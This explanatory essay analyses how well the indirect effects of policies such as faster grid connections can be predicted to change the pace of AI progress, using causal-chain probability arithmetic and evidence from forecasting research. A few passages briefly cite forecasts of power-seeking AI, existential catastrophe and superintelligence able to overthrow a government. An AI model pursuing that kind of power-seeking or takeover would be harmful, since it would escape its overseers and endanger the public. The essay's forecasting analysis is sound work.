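# How far the indirect effects of technology policy on AI progress can be predicted

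## What is an indirect effect on AI progress, and what would it mean to predict one?

An indirect effect on AI progress, or second-order effect, is a change in the speed of AI's improvement that happens only through some intermediate change. A law capping the size of training runs would act on AI directly, whereas a visa rule or a quicker permit for a power line first affects something AI developers need, such as staff or electricity, which may then change AI progress. A causal chain is the sequence of causes and effects from a policy or discovery to AI progress, and each step in it is a link.

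Governments set policies of this kind constantly, mostly for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. People who want AI to arrive sooner, later, or in one country before another would like to know how those policies affect it. The question is older than the current AI boom. A 2012 argument depended on whether trouble at chip factories would slow AI down, and a 2013 inquiry was about whether anyone can usefully plan decades ahead.

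### The inputs

AI developers need chips, electricity, algorithms, data, researchers and money. Chips and electricity provide compute, the computing power used to develop and run AI systems. Algorithms are the methods a model uses to learn and answer, and algorithmic progress means getting the same capability with less compute. Data is the text, code and practice problems that models learn from. Researchers put all this together, though AI systems now do some of the work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes this happening inside the company in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026).

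Companies have to buy the rest. The International Energy Agency (IEA), in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026), put the largest technology companies' capital spending above $400 billion in 2025 and expected it to rise a further 75% in 2026. These companies can no longer fund data centres from their own balance sheets alone, so how fast they build depends partly on how willing investors are to fund them.

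A policy can affect AI progress through any of these inputs. Export controls affect access to chips, immigration law affects access to researchers, and a central bank that raises interest rates makes nearly all the inputs harder to pay for.

The effect of changing one input to AI progress depends on how the other inputs are changing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, estimates that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. Multiplying compute by this gain in efficiency gives effective compute, so if a lab doubles its compute in a year while its algorithms become six times as efficient, its effective compute rises twelvefold. At that rate, a policy that gave every lab a one-time 10% increase in compute would equal about 19 days of algorithmic progress, and a doubling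 would equal about four and a half months. This probably understates the gain, because labs find better algorithms by running experiments, which also use compute.

### From the grid to the model

Electricity is a good example because the shortage is current and the links are fairly easy to see. In its *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, the IEA projected that data centres would double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030. *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (Asianet Newsable, 2026) reported the agency's warning that slow grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment are holding the industry back. Planned data centres in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the grids there can support, and the IEA expects that "not all this prospective capacity will be built".

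On 16 November 2026 PJM Interconnection, which runs the largest US grid, asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to approve a faster way of connecting large data centres and power plants. Before one can join the grid, the operator simulates how it would change power flows at peak demand and works out which lines and equipment need upgrading. According to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026), PJM would study data centres and power plants together and finish in one year instead of two. The hope is that faster connections would bring more power to run more compute, which would allow more experiments and lead to better models.

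Each link also depends on other conditions. Shorter studies lead to earlier connections only if projects stay in the queue and someone builds the transmission lines. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) reports that developers withdrew 72% of the connection requests they had made since 2000, many of them speculative or duplicates, and a withdrawal can force the operator to redo its studies of the projects behind it in the queue. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026), citing the IEA, reports that a renewable power plant takes one to five years, some very large data centres take about as long, and transmission works take three to five times longer.

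The developer can then turn power into compute only if it has chips to run. The IEA expects a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips require, to last at least through 2027. A bottleneck is an input that limits the whole process and has no good replacement in the period considered. Where memory is the bottleneck, another gigawatt of electricity adds no compute.

Each lab decides how to divide new compute among training bigger models, trying out research ideas and answering more customers' queries, and outsiders seldom know the split. Anthropic has proposed that labs publish how they allocate compute, as one of three measurements for tracking the pace of development.

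Some formal work covers the last link, from compute to better models. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) modelled the "time horizon" of AI systems, which is the length of task a system completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. They observed that time horizon and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. Assuming that investment in compute also drives algorithmic progress, they derived that growth in time horizon must be proportional to growth in compute. If so, a policy that slows the growth of compute slows AI progress proportionally. But the model's assumptions rule out a "software-only singularity", in which AI takes over AI research and algorithms improve ever faster on the same hardware. If that is likely, compute, and therefore the grid, deserves less weight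 in predictions of AI progress.

### Sign, size, timing and who gains

The least a forecaster can predict about a chain like this is the sign of the effect, meaning whether the policy speeds AI up or slows it down. People in the industry dispute even the sign for PJM's plan, though it looks obvious. The Business Times' *Biggest US power grid proposes plan to regulators to cut wait times* (2026) reports that the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, told PJM's board in October that a combined study process might lead to longer delays. The group has a motive to object, since its members may have to pay a larger share of grid costs, but the objection is hard to dismiss outright because nobody has run the new process yet. Mondaq's *"Large Loads"—Meaning Data Centers—Won't Wait* (2026) summarises an article by the economists Jeff Makholm and Laura Olive, who doubt the regulator's whole approach,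 partly because they do not regard the grid operators as disinterested.

The size of an indirect effect is harder to predict. *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* (2026), from the US policy research organisation RAND, estimates that reforms to connection rules could unlock 65 to 130 gigawatts across the country by 2030. For comparison, OpenAI's Stargate campus in Texas should draw 1.2 gigawatts at peak. With permitting reform, better use of existing lines and more backup generation, the range becomes 92 to 297 gigawatts. The high end is about three times the low end, and this is only an early step between policy and AI progress. How much of the power would go to AI is a further uncertainty. The combined range also just adds up the low ends and the high ends of four separate estimates, even though RAND stresses that the reforms depend on one another and that fixing one barrier alone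 will probably do less, so connection reform by itself could well fall short of 65 gigawatts.

A prediction also has to account for the lag between a cause and its effect. PJM expects to open the first application window under the new process in late November 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026). With a 12-month study, the first projects would get their results around the end of 2028, and any upgrades would be built after that. If Epoch AI's rate holds until then, a given capability will take about a thirty-sixth of the training compute it takes now, so the same gigawatt will supply a rather different industry. Some data centres might connect sooner, because PJM has asked to start new services in March 2027 that would allow early connection for those that agree to cut their power use on request.

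A forecast can also cover who gains. Stricter deposit requirements for joining the queue favour developers with cash in hand. Location also matters, so two companies with identical plans could fare quite differently under one national policy. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) describes how six regional operators answered the same federal orders with different rules. New England's operator would require customers who want guaranteed service to bring new power supply, whereas the Southwest Power Pool would share upgrade costs across its region up to a cap and bill the customer for the excess.

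### Pace, gap and use

"AI progress" can mean several things, and a policy may affect one without affecting another. In the strict sense, it is how fast the world's best systems, often called the frontier, improve. People also use the phrase for the gap between countries, usually the United States and China, or for how widely people and firms use AI.

The pace of frontier AI progress has no single agreed measure. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of its training. Loss helps to forecast how strong a model will be after that stage. It does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. A policy that improved only the second stage would therefore not change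 the loss.

A policy can affect the gap between countries quite differently from the pace of AI progress. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026) puts Chinese labs six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely, which they do partly by training on American models' outputs and adopting efficiency gains that American labs have already proven. A policy that slowed American labs would therefore slow Chinese labs too, and ChinaTalk expects limits on American compute to shrink the US lead but not eliminate it. Conversely, faster grid connections in the United States would help American labs first, since the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were there as of May 2025. Chinese labs would then get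 some of the benefit by following, so the gap would widen by less than the frontier had advanced.

AI can also become more widely used without becoming more capable. If all the extra compute from PJM's plan went to serving customers, more people would use AI, perhaps at lower prices, but the world's best system would not improve, at least until the revenue was invested in research. A country can lead in applying AI while trailing in building stronger models. The IEA describes these as two races running alongside each other, with China particularly focused on applying AI across the economy.

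### Why an effect is harder to check than an event

Saying that a policy or discovery will speed up AI means comparing a world with it to a world without it. The world without it is called the counterfactual, and nobody can observe it.

It is also easy to get the counterfactual wrong. When xAI's data centre in Memphis came online in 2024, it could reportedly draw only eight megawatts from the grid. Works in Progress recounts that the company installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines on the site instead of waiting for a bigger connection. A prompt connection might have sped up xAI's models slightly, but the main difference might have been a smaller bill for turbines. Replacing a restricted or costly input with another is called substitution, and it weakens a policy's effect. Substitution is limited here because the IEA calculates that reliable on-site gas power needs 30% to 70% more generating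 capacity than the data centre's demand, and turbines are scarce. Without a faster grid connection, then, some projects would build the same data centre at a higher cost, while others would build it later or not at all.

If someone predicts that the federal regulator will rule on PJM's plan within the 120 days PJM requested, anyone can look up the answer in March 2027. A prediction that approval will bring some AI capability forward by three months can't be settled this way, because observers will see only when the capability arrives and will have to estimate when it would otherwise have arrived. They can still test the early links between approval and the capability by checking how long PJM's studies take and how many megawatts it connects.

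Analysts usually estimate what would have happened without a policy by extending the past trend, but the trend in AI progress has changed. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* (2025) finds that the best score on its index of capabilities began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. On the time-horizon measure, progress sped up by 40% that October. If a policy had taken effect in April 2024, an analyst who extended the earlier trend would have credited it with nearly doubling the pace of AI progress, even though the change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

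Better access to the labs helps less than one might hope. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluation group METR tried to establish how much AI was speeding up research at a single company in a single month, a narrower question than the effect of any policy. METR used confidential evidence from inside the company, though Anthropic removed most of the important parts of it from the published version. Much of the evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations remained uncertain what it showed overall.

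## How does uncertainty grow along a chain of causes?

METR could not settle how much AI was speeding up research at one company, so a forecast that passes through four or five steps will be even less certain. How much less depends on whether the question is about sign, size or timing, because uncertainty about each builds up by a different rule. These rules are simple enough to work by hand. The numbers in the worked examples are illustrative and describe no actual policy unless a source is cited.

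### Sign

Epidemiologists draw diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. An arrow gets a plus sign if raising the cause raises the effect, and a minus sign if raising the cause lowers the effect. The sign of a path is the product of the signs of its arrows, so two minuses make a plus. *Causal Diagrams*, a guide to the method, allows a plus only if raising the cause raises the effect across the population, or leaves it unchanged, whatever values the effect's other causes take. If any arrow on a path meets neither this condition nor the matching one for a minus, the path has no defined sign.

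Few links between a policy and AI progress would satisfy the rule. PJM's combined study process might shorten waits if few projects drop out and lengthen them if many do, so the first arrow of the grid chain would have no definite sign. Forecasters can relax the rule by giving each arrow a probability instead of a definite sign.

Suppose that link *i* has the expected sign with probability p_i, independently of the other links. Score the link +1 if it has the expected sign and −1 if it has the opposite one. Its average score is p_i − (1 − p_i), or 2p_i − 1. The chain's score is the product of the links' scores, because a second reversal undoes the first, and for independent links the average of the product equals the product of the averages. If P is the probability that the whole chain has the expected sign, the chain's average score is also 2P − 1. Setting the two equal gives

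P = ½ [1 + (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1) … (2pₙ − 1)]

If each of three links independently has an 80% chance of having the expected sign, the chance of being right minus the chance of being wrong is 0.6 for each link and 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216 for the whole chain. The chain therefore has the expected sign with a probability of (1 + 0.216) / 2, or 61%. With five such links, the probability is 54%.

| Confidence in each link | 3 links | 5 links | 10 links |
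|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 95% | 91% |
| 95% | 86% | 80% | 67% |
| 90% | 76% | 66% | 55% |
| 80% | 61% | 54% | 50% |

Multiplying five probabilities of 80% gives 33%, the chance that every link behaves as expected. But the final effect also goes in the predicted direction when two or four links reverse, so as the chain gets longer, the chance of predicting that direction correctly approaches 50%, no better than a guess, rather than zero. One weak link can bring the whole chain close to 50%. Four links at 95% and one at 60% give 57%, and a single link at 50% makes the whole chain 50% however certain the others are.

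Links can also fail without reversing, as when extra electricity goes unused because a memory shortage limits the supply of chips. Suppose each of three links independently works as expected 80% of the time, does nothing 15% of the time and reverses 5% of the time. The chain then has a 52% chance of the expected effect, a 39% chance of no effect and a just under 10% chance of the opposite effect. It is therefore often better to make a weaker forecast. In this example, "this will speed AI up" would be right about half the time, while "this won't slow AI down" would be right 90% of the time.

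### Size

An elasticity is the percentage change in an effect for a one percent change in its cause, and elasticities multiply along a chain. If a subsidy makes some input 10% more plentiful and each of the next four links has an elasticity of 0.5, the increase shrinks to roughly 5%, then 2.5%, then 1.2%, and finally about 0.6%. If the last quantity in the chain is effective compute, the subsidy adds the equivalent of little more than one day of algorithmic progress at the rate Epoch AI estimates.

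Elasticities below 1 are common because companies switch to substitutes and because other inputs run short. An elasticity above 1 would amplify the initial change, and AI systems that speed up AI research might produce one.

Taking logarithms turns the product of the elasticities into a sum, and when independent quantities are added, their variances add too (the variance is the square of the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread). If an analyst knows each of four independent elasticities to within a factor of 2, the variance of the total is four times that of one link. The standard deviation is therefore twice as large, and the analyst knows the product to within a factor of 2², or 4. The 0.6% could then be anything from 0.15% to 2.4%. For *n* such links, the factor is 2 raised to the square root of *n*. The worst case for four links is a factor of 16, which would require all four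 errors to point the same way.

When one link is much less certain than the others, it accounts for most of the uncertainty in the product. If an analyst knows three links to within 20% and the fourth only to within a factor of 10, the product is uncertain by a factor of 10.2. Perfect knowledge of the first three links would reduce that only to 10. A research budget is therefore best spent on the least certain link, which in AI policy is seldom the one with the best data.

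### Opposing paths

Most policies affect AI progress through more than one path. A tax on data centres' electricity would reduce compute, but it would also give labs a stronger reason to look for efficient algorithms. Suppose one path adds 10 units to AI progress and another subtracts 8, each with a standard deviation of 3. The sign of each effect alone is more than 99% certain. The net effect is +2, with a standard deviation of about 4.2 (the square root of 3² + 3²), so the probability that it is positive is only 68%. To be 95% sure of the sign, the forecaster would need to cut the standard deviation of each path from 3 to less than 0.9.

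Two well-informed people can agree about every mechanism by which a policy acts and still disagree about whether it speeds up or slows AI progress. Each can point to a well-supported chain of causes, but the direction of the net effect depends on the sizes of the individual effects, which neither person has measured well.

*Assessing statistical significance in causal graphs* describes a shortcut for predicting whether a change in one gene or compound will raise or lower the level of another, by multiplying the signs (positive or negative) of the effects along the shortest path between them. In policy, the shortest path tends to lead to the effect legislators intended, while substitution and other side effects come through longer paths, so the shortcut would be biased towards predicting that policies work.

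The stricter rule comes from *Minimal sufficient causation and directed acyclic graphs* (2009). To call two variables positively associated in this sense, it requires that every directed path between them have a positive sign and that anything that causes both push them the same way. The requirement about common causes matters when estimating effects from historical data. Investors who are enthusiastic about AI fund both power plants and research staff, so the two would rise together even if new power plants did nothing for research.

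### Timing

The delays along a chain of causes add up. Suppose a chain like PJM's grid plan starts now. The new process opens after a year, the study takes another year, construction takes two, and a lab needs one more to turn the new compute into a better model. The first two figures follow PJM's schedule, and the other two are guesses. The total is five years, so the effect would arrive at the end of 2031. If the standard deviations of the four delays are six months, three months, a year and six months, the standard deviation of the total is 15 months, and there is about a two-thirds chance that the effect arrives between September 2030 and March 2033.

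Adding up the most likely length of each step probably gives too early a completion date, because building work runs late more often than it runs early. Some steps also run side by side, so the project has to wait for the slowest. If power and chips each have an independent 50% chance of being ready by some date, the chance that both are ready by then is 25%. However, companies that expect a rule may order turbines or sign leases before it takes effect, which could bring the date forward.

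An indirect effect may arrive too late to matter. A policy can change the date at which AI takes over AI research only if the chain of causes finishes before that date.

Forecasts of the date differ widely. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows AI development substantially. They mean roughly the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They work at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, and also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

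In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) asked Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind about this. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, 13 years after Kokotajlo's date for automated AI research. Full automation is a broader milestone, so that gap overstates their disagreement. A fairer comparison is the chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, which Erdil puts at about 20% and Kokotajlo at above 50%. They disagree mainly about the software-only singularity. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to expect, for example, ten years of progress in six months.

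Other recent estimates tend toward early dates. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), the safety researcher Paul Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel expects superintelligence by 2030.

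This disagreement matters more for the five-year grid chain than anything about grids. If the AI Futures Project is right, the chain finishes about four years too late to affect when AI research becomes automated, and even PJM's first study results, due around the end of 2028, come after that automation. If Erdil is right, the chain probably finishes years before it. Someone who gives the two views even odds should cut the predicted effect by about half before calculating anything else.

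The deadline is itself a forecast, and it has changed repeatedly. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reported that the AI Futures Project's December 2025 update had pushed superintelligence back to 2034. By spring the group was shortening its forecasts. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had become only slightly shorter and that they were somewhat more confident in them. Less than three months later, they shortened them sharply. Erdil's forecast has changed too. In an April 2025 interview with Patel, he and Tamay Besiroglu put artificial general intelligence about three decades away.

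The main reason for the November change was METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was progressing at about twice its historical rate, said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not surprise it, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI. The most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. This miss is a reason to distrust the model, and they say they could not reach strong conclusions about what had gone wrong. They then estimated a new date in several ways. Extrapolating the recent growth in AI's "research taste", roughly its judgement about which experiments to run, gives July or September 2027. Extrapolating staff reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. The old model, restricted to runs that match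 the 1.7-fold figure, gives a median of February 2027.

A policy can still affect AI progress if its effects arrive after AI research is automated. Automated researchers run on chips, so if compute still limits them, a power line that opens in 2031 might matter more than it would today. If there is a software-only singularity, in which AI improves rapidly without more hardware, the labs will have made most of their gains with the data centres they already had. A deliberate slowdown would give slow-acting policies more time to take effect, so whether an indirect effect arrives in time also depends on separate, direct policies.

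### When errors travel together

An analyst's errors about different links are often correlated, because the analyst judges all the links from the same picture of the industry. The calculations so far assume that these errors are independent.

The chain of five independent links at 80% had the expected sign 54% of the time. But the links may all depend on the analyst's general picture, for instance that compute is what holds the labs back. If that picture has a two-thirds chance of being right, and each link holds with a probability of 95% when it is right and 50% when it is wrong, the average confidence in a link is still 80%. The chain, however, now has the expected sign 70% of the time. Much of the doubt about each link is doubt about the same general picture, and the formula for independent links counts that doubt five times.

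Shared errors usually make the size of the overall effect more uncertain. If the errors in the four elasticities have a correlation of 0.5, the product is uncertain by a factor of 9 instead of 4. An analyst who tends to overestimate how strongly companies respond to prices will do so at every link, and the overestimates compound. Errors can also offset each other. If an analyst knows the combined effect of two links fairly well but not how to divide it between them, overestimating one means underestimating the other, so the product is less uncertain than either estimate.

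When two paths have opposing effects, correlation between their errors makes the sign of the net effect easier to predict. If the +10 and the −8 both depend on how strictly officials enforce a rule, stricter enforcement enlarges both, so the errors partly offset each other. With a correlation of 0.8 between the two errors, the probability of a positive net effect rises from 68% to 85%.

The same caution applies to the forecasts of automated AI research. Several of the methods that Lifland and colleagues used draw on METR's report or Anthropic's own figures, so their agreement on 2027 or 2028 is weaker support than agreement among methods with separate evidence would be. If Anthropic's staff overrate how much AI helps them, more than one of the dates is too early.

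### Measuring the middle of a chain

A forecaster who can observe an intermediate step no longer has to predict the steps before it. Once PJM has connected its first projects under the new process, forecasters can count the megawatts, which might reduce a chain of five uncertain links to three. If each link has an 80% chance of having the expected sign, the chance that the overall effect does too rises from 54% to 61%. Measuring two of the four links reduces the uncertainty about size from a factor of 4 to a factor of 2.7. These gains are modest because the unmeasured links are still hard to predict. With two remaining links at 95% each, the overall effect would have a 90% chance of having the expected sign.

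The count still has to be compared with an estimate of what would have happened without the policy, and it omits any effect that bypasses the measured step. For example, the policy might lead investors to expect plentiful power and put money into AI companies before the first cable is live.

Sometimes one measurement can replace estimates of several links. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's relation between compute and time horizon covers experiments, algorithms and training together, so forecasters don't have to estimate an elasticity for each, but it rests on its own assumptions.

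The drawback of waiting for data is that by the time PJM's megawatts are recorded, the policy will be hard to reverse and, if the AI Futures Project's forecast is right, the outcome of most interest will already have happened.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

A more basic objection is that breaking a forecast into stages itself introduces error. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI alignment, named this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. *Multiple stage fallacy* recounts the standard example. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him at most a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to less than 2%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets put his chance at 75%.

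Yudkowsky sees three problems with such estimates. First, the probability of each stage should assume that all the earlier stages have happened, but people who try to imagine this change their minds much less than they would if they saw it happen. If Trump has won four stages, for example, Silver's view of Republican voters was mistaken. Second, people overlook other routes to the same result. Third, they prefer middling probabilities to extreme ones, so a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by listing more stages. Yudkowsky calls the method "a doomed methodology" and advises giving it up.

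Jeff Kaufman's blog post *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) defended estimating probabilities step by step. Yudkowsky had called Kaufman's estimate for cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, an egregious case of the fallacy. Kaufman replied that the probabilities in that estimate were conditional on the earlier steps and that no other route to revival looked likely enough to matter. He conceded that it is very hard to imagine earlier surprises fully, and called this a reason to take such predictions less seriously. But two failures don't show that a method generally fails. Kaufman pointed to companies that estimate step by step how many visitors to a website will end up buying something, and do much better than they would by guessing the total.

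The example supports staged forecasts only where somebody has data on the stages. A shop has records of thousands of visitors going from one page to the next, but a new grid rule or visa rule goes through its chain of causes once. There may still be records for the early links, such as how often projects leave a queue, but there usually aren't any for the later ones.

Another defence is that the alternatives have biases too. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, warned that using too few premises can hide how many things a conclusion requires. Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of six premises and got about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. A version with three premises also gave about 5%, but this is a limited check, because Carlsmith was used to thinking in six premises and was trying to keep the numbers consistent. Low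 and high guesses for the six premises gave answers from about 1% to 40%, and by May 2022 Carlsmith's overall estimate had risen above 10%. In this case, the number of premises affected the answer much less than the probabilities assigned to them.

A more recent exchange shows how an estimate can fail even when its author knows about the fallacy. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog gave five reasons why superintelligent AI might not destroy or disempower humanity, with probabilities of 10%, 70%, 70%, 60% and 20%, which leave a 2.6% chance that it does. Bentham's Bulldog argued that the estimate conditioned on the earlier stages, and that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply. Max Harms, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered that claiming to condition on the earlier stages isn't the same as doing it. The stages also left out routes to disaster such as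 deliberate misuse, which Bentham's Bulldog elsewhere put at 8%, about three times the estimate for the whole chain.

Harms also shows that splitting a forecast into many steps can inflate a probability. If a forecaster gives a 99% chance of surviving superintelligent AI in each of the next hundred years, because 99% sounds reasonable each time, the forecast implies a 63% chance that it kills everyone within the century.

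When the question is the sign of a policy's effect, the fallacy pushes the probability towards 50% rather than towards zero, as it did with Silver's estimate. Suppose an analyst is 95% sure that more compute leads to better models, then splits that link into five smaller ones to be more rigorous. Each smaller link would need a probability of about 99% to match the original judgement, and few people feel comfortable writing 99% five times. If the analyst writes 90% for each link, which still sounds confident, the combined probability is only 66%.

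Someone who wants to call a policy's effect unknowable can keep adding links to the causal chain until it looks that way. A forecaster can guard against this by estimating the chain twice, once in two or three broad links and once in detail, preferably with different people making each estimate. If the detailed estimate is much less certain, either it includes a weak link that the broad one missed, or the people who made it were reluctant to assign high probabilities. Checking each link in turn should show which.

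## How well do people forecast distant outcomes and the effects of policies?

An estimate based on a causal chain can't be more reliable than the judgements that supply its probabilities. To estimate a policy's indirect effect on AI, a forecaster has to judge what the world will look like in several years and how much the policy would change it. Researchers have studied the first skill far more than the second, and even for the first there is little evidence about forecasts beyond about five years.

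### The long-range record

In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, tried to find out how accurate forecasts of ten years or more tend to be. This is mostly impossible to determine, because many old forecasts are too vague to score and good data for checking the precise ones is hard to find. For example, someone predicted in 1964 that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, and whether that came true depends on what "reliable" means. For a precise 1967 prediction of how many Americans would be 14 or older in 2000, the available sources disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 or older.

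Few of these forecasters stated how confident they were, so we can't tell a confident mistake from a tentative one. It is also hard to know how difficult the questions were, and anyone can build a good record by answering easy ones, such as whether the world's population will stay above five billion. Since hardly anyone planned to check the forecasts, the forecasters had little reason to try hard. Muehlhauser commissioned a new review of old forecasts from researchers who had already done a fairly transparent one, but decided that the new one didn't support major conclusions either. The usual lists of famous failures or successes are even weaker evidence, because their compilers choose which examples to include.

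Forecasting tournaments avoid most of these problems, but they cover short periods. In the Good Judgment Project, a large American tournament, most forecasts looked one to six months ahead. Muehlhauser reports that about a year before a question closed, ordinary participants were no better than chance at picking the more likely outcome. The best participants, called superforecasters, did much better than chance, and were about as accurate a year out as four months out. That is encouraging, but a year is still much shorter than the five years that the chain of effects through the grid takes in the earlier examples.

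The most cited study of long-range forecasting is *Expert Political Judgment*, by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. He followed 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism for 20 years, according to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*. Cato Unbound reports about 28,000 predictions and WNYC more than 82,000, probably because experts rated three possible outcomes for each event, as Collins describes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. The average expert was only slightly more accurate than random guessing, and slightly less accurate than a rule that always predicted more of the same.

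Muehlhauser reviewed the scores of Tetlock's experts and found a smaller decline than Tetlock suggested in 2015, when he wrote that their accuracy had "declined toward chance five years out". People often cite that line as proof that nobody can forecast further ahead, but the "long-term" forecasts in Tetlock's 2005 book mostly covered three to five years, because few of the longer ones had reached their end dates.

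### Nuclear weapons and borders after 25 years

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts made by 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that each of about 20 countries would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast whether borders would change through secession, force or negotiation in 40 cases. The longest forecasts ran until 2022. The researchers chose these topics because they change slowly, which gives forecasters a reasonable chance of being right.

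The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a 50% forecast always scores 0.25. Because most countries neither build bombs nor lose territory, always predicting "no change" scores well, so the forecasters needed to beat that. The researchers also compared them with a rule that gave every case the true average frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance.

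| Topic and horizon | No change | True average frequency | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

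Experts forecast the spread of nuclear weapons well even 25 years ahead. They gave an average probability of 72% in cases where a country went on to declare itself a nuclear power and 9% in the others, compared with 52% and 13% for non-experts. When experts gave a country a probability above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts. Expertise made no difference to forecasts about borders, where errors grew with the horizon about 2.5 times as fast as they did for nuclear weapons.

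The researchers themselves caution against relying too heavily on these scores. All the nuclear forecasting successes come from three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea). Only 15 of the forecasters counted as nuclear experts, and they spent about a minute on each country. The scores also reflect only one of the ways history could have gone. The experts gave Iran about an even chance of acquiring nuclear weapons within 25 years. If it had done so and led other countries in the region and beyond to follow, the experts' advantage could have disappeared, according to a follow-up by the same team, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024).

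The follow-up also discusses why the spread of nuclear weapons was so much easier to forecast than border changes. The political scientist Daniel Treisman had proposed that the causes of proliferation are more regular. A country needs certain materials, skills and motives to build a bomb, and an expert can check for each. Borders change for many different local reasons, and few people know the politics of Sri Lanka, Nigeria and Canada equally well.

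This record covers easier questions than how AI capabilities will develop. AI capabilities change quickly, and a forecast of "no change" would have been badly wrong for years. Some of a policy's early effects are closer to what Tetlock tested, such as whether a grid operator will still have a long connection queue in ten years.

### Arrhenius, Wiener and *The Limits to Growth*

Accurate forecasts are useful only if people can act on them. In 2013 Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), asked Jonah Sinick to study past attempts to plan decades ahead. MIRI was trying to influence AI events that it thought were decades away, and it hoped to learn how well such planning works and what predicts success. *Can we know what to do about AI?* (Muehlhauser and Sinick 2013) contains their emails, in which they look for cases where a targeted action had no lasting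 effect, failed to achieve its aim or backfired.

Many people remember *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a famous study of population and resource depletion, as a failed prophecy of doom. Sinick's first impression was similar, since the authors were young and seemed to have overlooked that one resource can be substituted for another. Sinick was ready to stop there, but Muehlhauser asked whether the analysis had actually been wrong. After reading most of the book, Sinick changed position. The book discusses substitution at length, and its central claim is that if resource use keeps growing exponentially, society will probably collapse by 2100. It is too early to tell whether that claim is right. The case does show how easily people can accept a forecast's reputation without checking what it predicted.

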